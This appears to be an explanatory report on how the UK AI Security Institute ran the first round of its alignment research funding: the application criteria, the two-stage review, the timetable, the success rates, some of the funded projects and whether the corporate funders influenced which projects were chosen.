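Applicants wrote 1,200 words to ask for as much as £1 million. They also chose the research area that fitted best and listed their team's five most relevant pieces of previous work. A rough budget was enough, and they could submit the form before their university had given all its approvals. So many people may have applied partly because applying took little work.

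AISI assessed the forms against five criteria.

| Criterion | What the proposal had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that served the Project's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear methods, and a realistic plan for the time and money requested |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement on existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, and a way for others to learn of them or use them |
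| Capacity | A team with the right expertise and a reasonable budget |

An application had to pass all five criteria, so great originality could not make up for an unrealistic plan. The AI Security Institute published no pass marks or weights. When an applicant asked which criterion tended to be decisive, the institute answered that it judged the forms "holistically".

A project did not need to produce software or a policy to count as actionable. AISI accepted research papers as deliverables, said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and funded Van Roy's mathematical model of misalignment.

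### The second stage: help from a Research Sponsor, then a separate panel

Each shortlisted applicant worked on a full application with an AISI researcher, called a Research Sponsor. The Sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, methods and budget, point out risks, and check the final draft. The applicant then submitted a full proposal and a detailed budget, and declared any changes that might affect eligibility.

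The Sponsor's role in the selection ended at that point. According to the AI Security Institute, Sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel because of "advocacy bias", the risk that they would favour proposals they had helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board made the decisions. In February 2026 the Institute mentioned expert reviewers and a moderation board, which were probably the panel and the Selection Board under different names.

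This separation applied only to the second stage. Under the published rules, Research Sponsors also reviewed the expressions of interest, and AISI rejected about 700 proposals at that stage, compared with 41 after the full applications. A proposal that conflicted with AISI researchers' view of alignment could therefore have failed before any independent panel saw it. However, these researchers knew the subject well, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

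Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. AISI told them they could revise their proposals for a future round, but none has opened.

### Did AISI keep to its timetable?

UK AISI published these dates for round 1:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Applications open |
| 10 September | Applications close |
| 17 September | Applicants receive first-stage results |
| 15 October | Shortlisted applicants submit full applications |
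| 5–19 November | Applicants receive funding decisions |

There appears to be no public record of when AISI actually sent the first-stage results or the funding decisions. (In its answers to applicants, it gave 18 September for the first-stage results, a day later than in the guidance.)

The first review looks hard to finish on time, because AISI had five working days between the deadline and the results. If 800 applicants had used their full word limits, reviewers would have had to read about 960,000 words and do due diligence. A large team could manage that, especially if it started on early applications in August, but it would have had to read each proposal fairly quickly.

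There is better reason to doubt that AISI made all 60 awards final in November. It had £15 million when the round opened, enough for about 33 projects at the eventual average of £450,000. Promising money to all 60 would have required most of the additional £12 million, which AISI did not announce until February. OpenAI made extra projects possible in this round, which suggests that some applicants had to wait for the new funding. But OpenAI and the other new members may have committed their money privately months earlier.

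The Canadian awards do not settle the question. In February 2026, Amii reported that its two researchers would receive their money "over the next year", so their projects had probably only just begun. That start was later than AISI's standard timetable implied, but AISI had told applicants it could accommodate one as late as March. The researchers may have known since November that they had won.

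### How many applications succeeded?

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rates were:

- First stage: 101 ÷ 800 = 12.6%, so under 13% reached the shortlist.
- Second stage: 60 ÷ 101 = 59% of the shortlist received funding.
- Overall: 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%, so under 8% of applications succeeded.

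The first and last figures are upper limits, because AISI gave the total number of applications only as "800+". With 850 applications, for example, the overall rate would be 7.1%.

Shortlisted applicants had a better than even chance of being funded, so four weeks of work on a full application was a reasonable risk. Shortlisting also made sense for AISI, because its researchers had to give detailed help to only 101 teams.

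The UK government said the winners came from eight countries. If it counted countries the same way AISI did, applicants from the other 34 won nothing. AISI did not publish the number of applications from each country, and some may have sent only one or two, so this does not show that AISI favoured certain countries.

At least three awards involved Stanford. One went to Silverstein and Ganguli's work on training methods. Stanford MS&E describes two more; Van Roy leads one and is taking part in the other. AISI evidently did not limit winners to one project per university, or even per researcher.

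Three of the funded projects show how much the work varied:

- LawZero, a non-profit, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for deployed AI systems.
- Bei Jiang, a researcher at Amii, is adapting statistical methods for rare events to measure language-model failures that ordinary tests miss.

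### Did the companies that paid influence the choice?

AI companies had an opportunity to influence which projects received money, but there is no public evidence that any of them used it to favour or block a project.

When the Project launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about the Project's independence. For instance, a company might prefer research that improves its products or avoid research that could support stricter regulation. City AM did not report that this had happened, and AISI had not yet chosen any projects.

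UK AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that final decisions would be based on the reviews. This rule applied to every member of the coalition, including companies. UK AISI did not publish the criteria or say how much weight a funder's score would carry.

OpenAI said its funding did not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process". The timing makes this more believable. AISI announced OpenAI as a member five months after applications closed, and expert reviewers had already assessed the proposals by then.

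But the existing process allowed funders to score applications, so OpenAI could have left it unchanged and still influenced which vetted projects its £5.6 million supported. OpenAI did not say whether it had scored any proposals. Its statement covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS do not appear to have made similar public statements.

A funder could at least restrict its money to certain projects, as the Canadian awards show. CIFAR reserved its contribution for Canadian research from the start. According to Amii, all four projects it funded are led by holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so the leaders already had ties to CIFAR. But CIFAR has an openly national purpose, and its example does not show that a company restricted its money this way.

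Any influence the funding companies had was probably limited. Applications had to pass AISI's five criteria regardless of a funder's opinion, so a company would have found it easier to choose among good proposals than to rescue a bad one. The award to LawZero is also mildly reassuring, because its project trains one component to have as little agency as possible, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI agents.

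When AISI announced the awards, it did not say which funder paid for each project or which funders scored the applications. Publishing that information would largely settle the matter.
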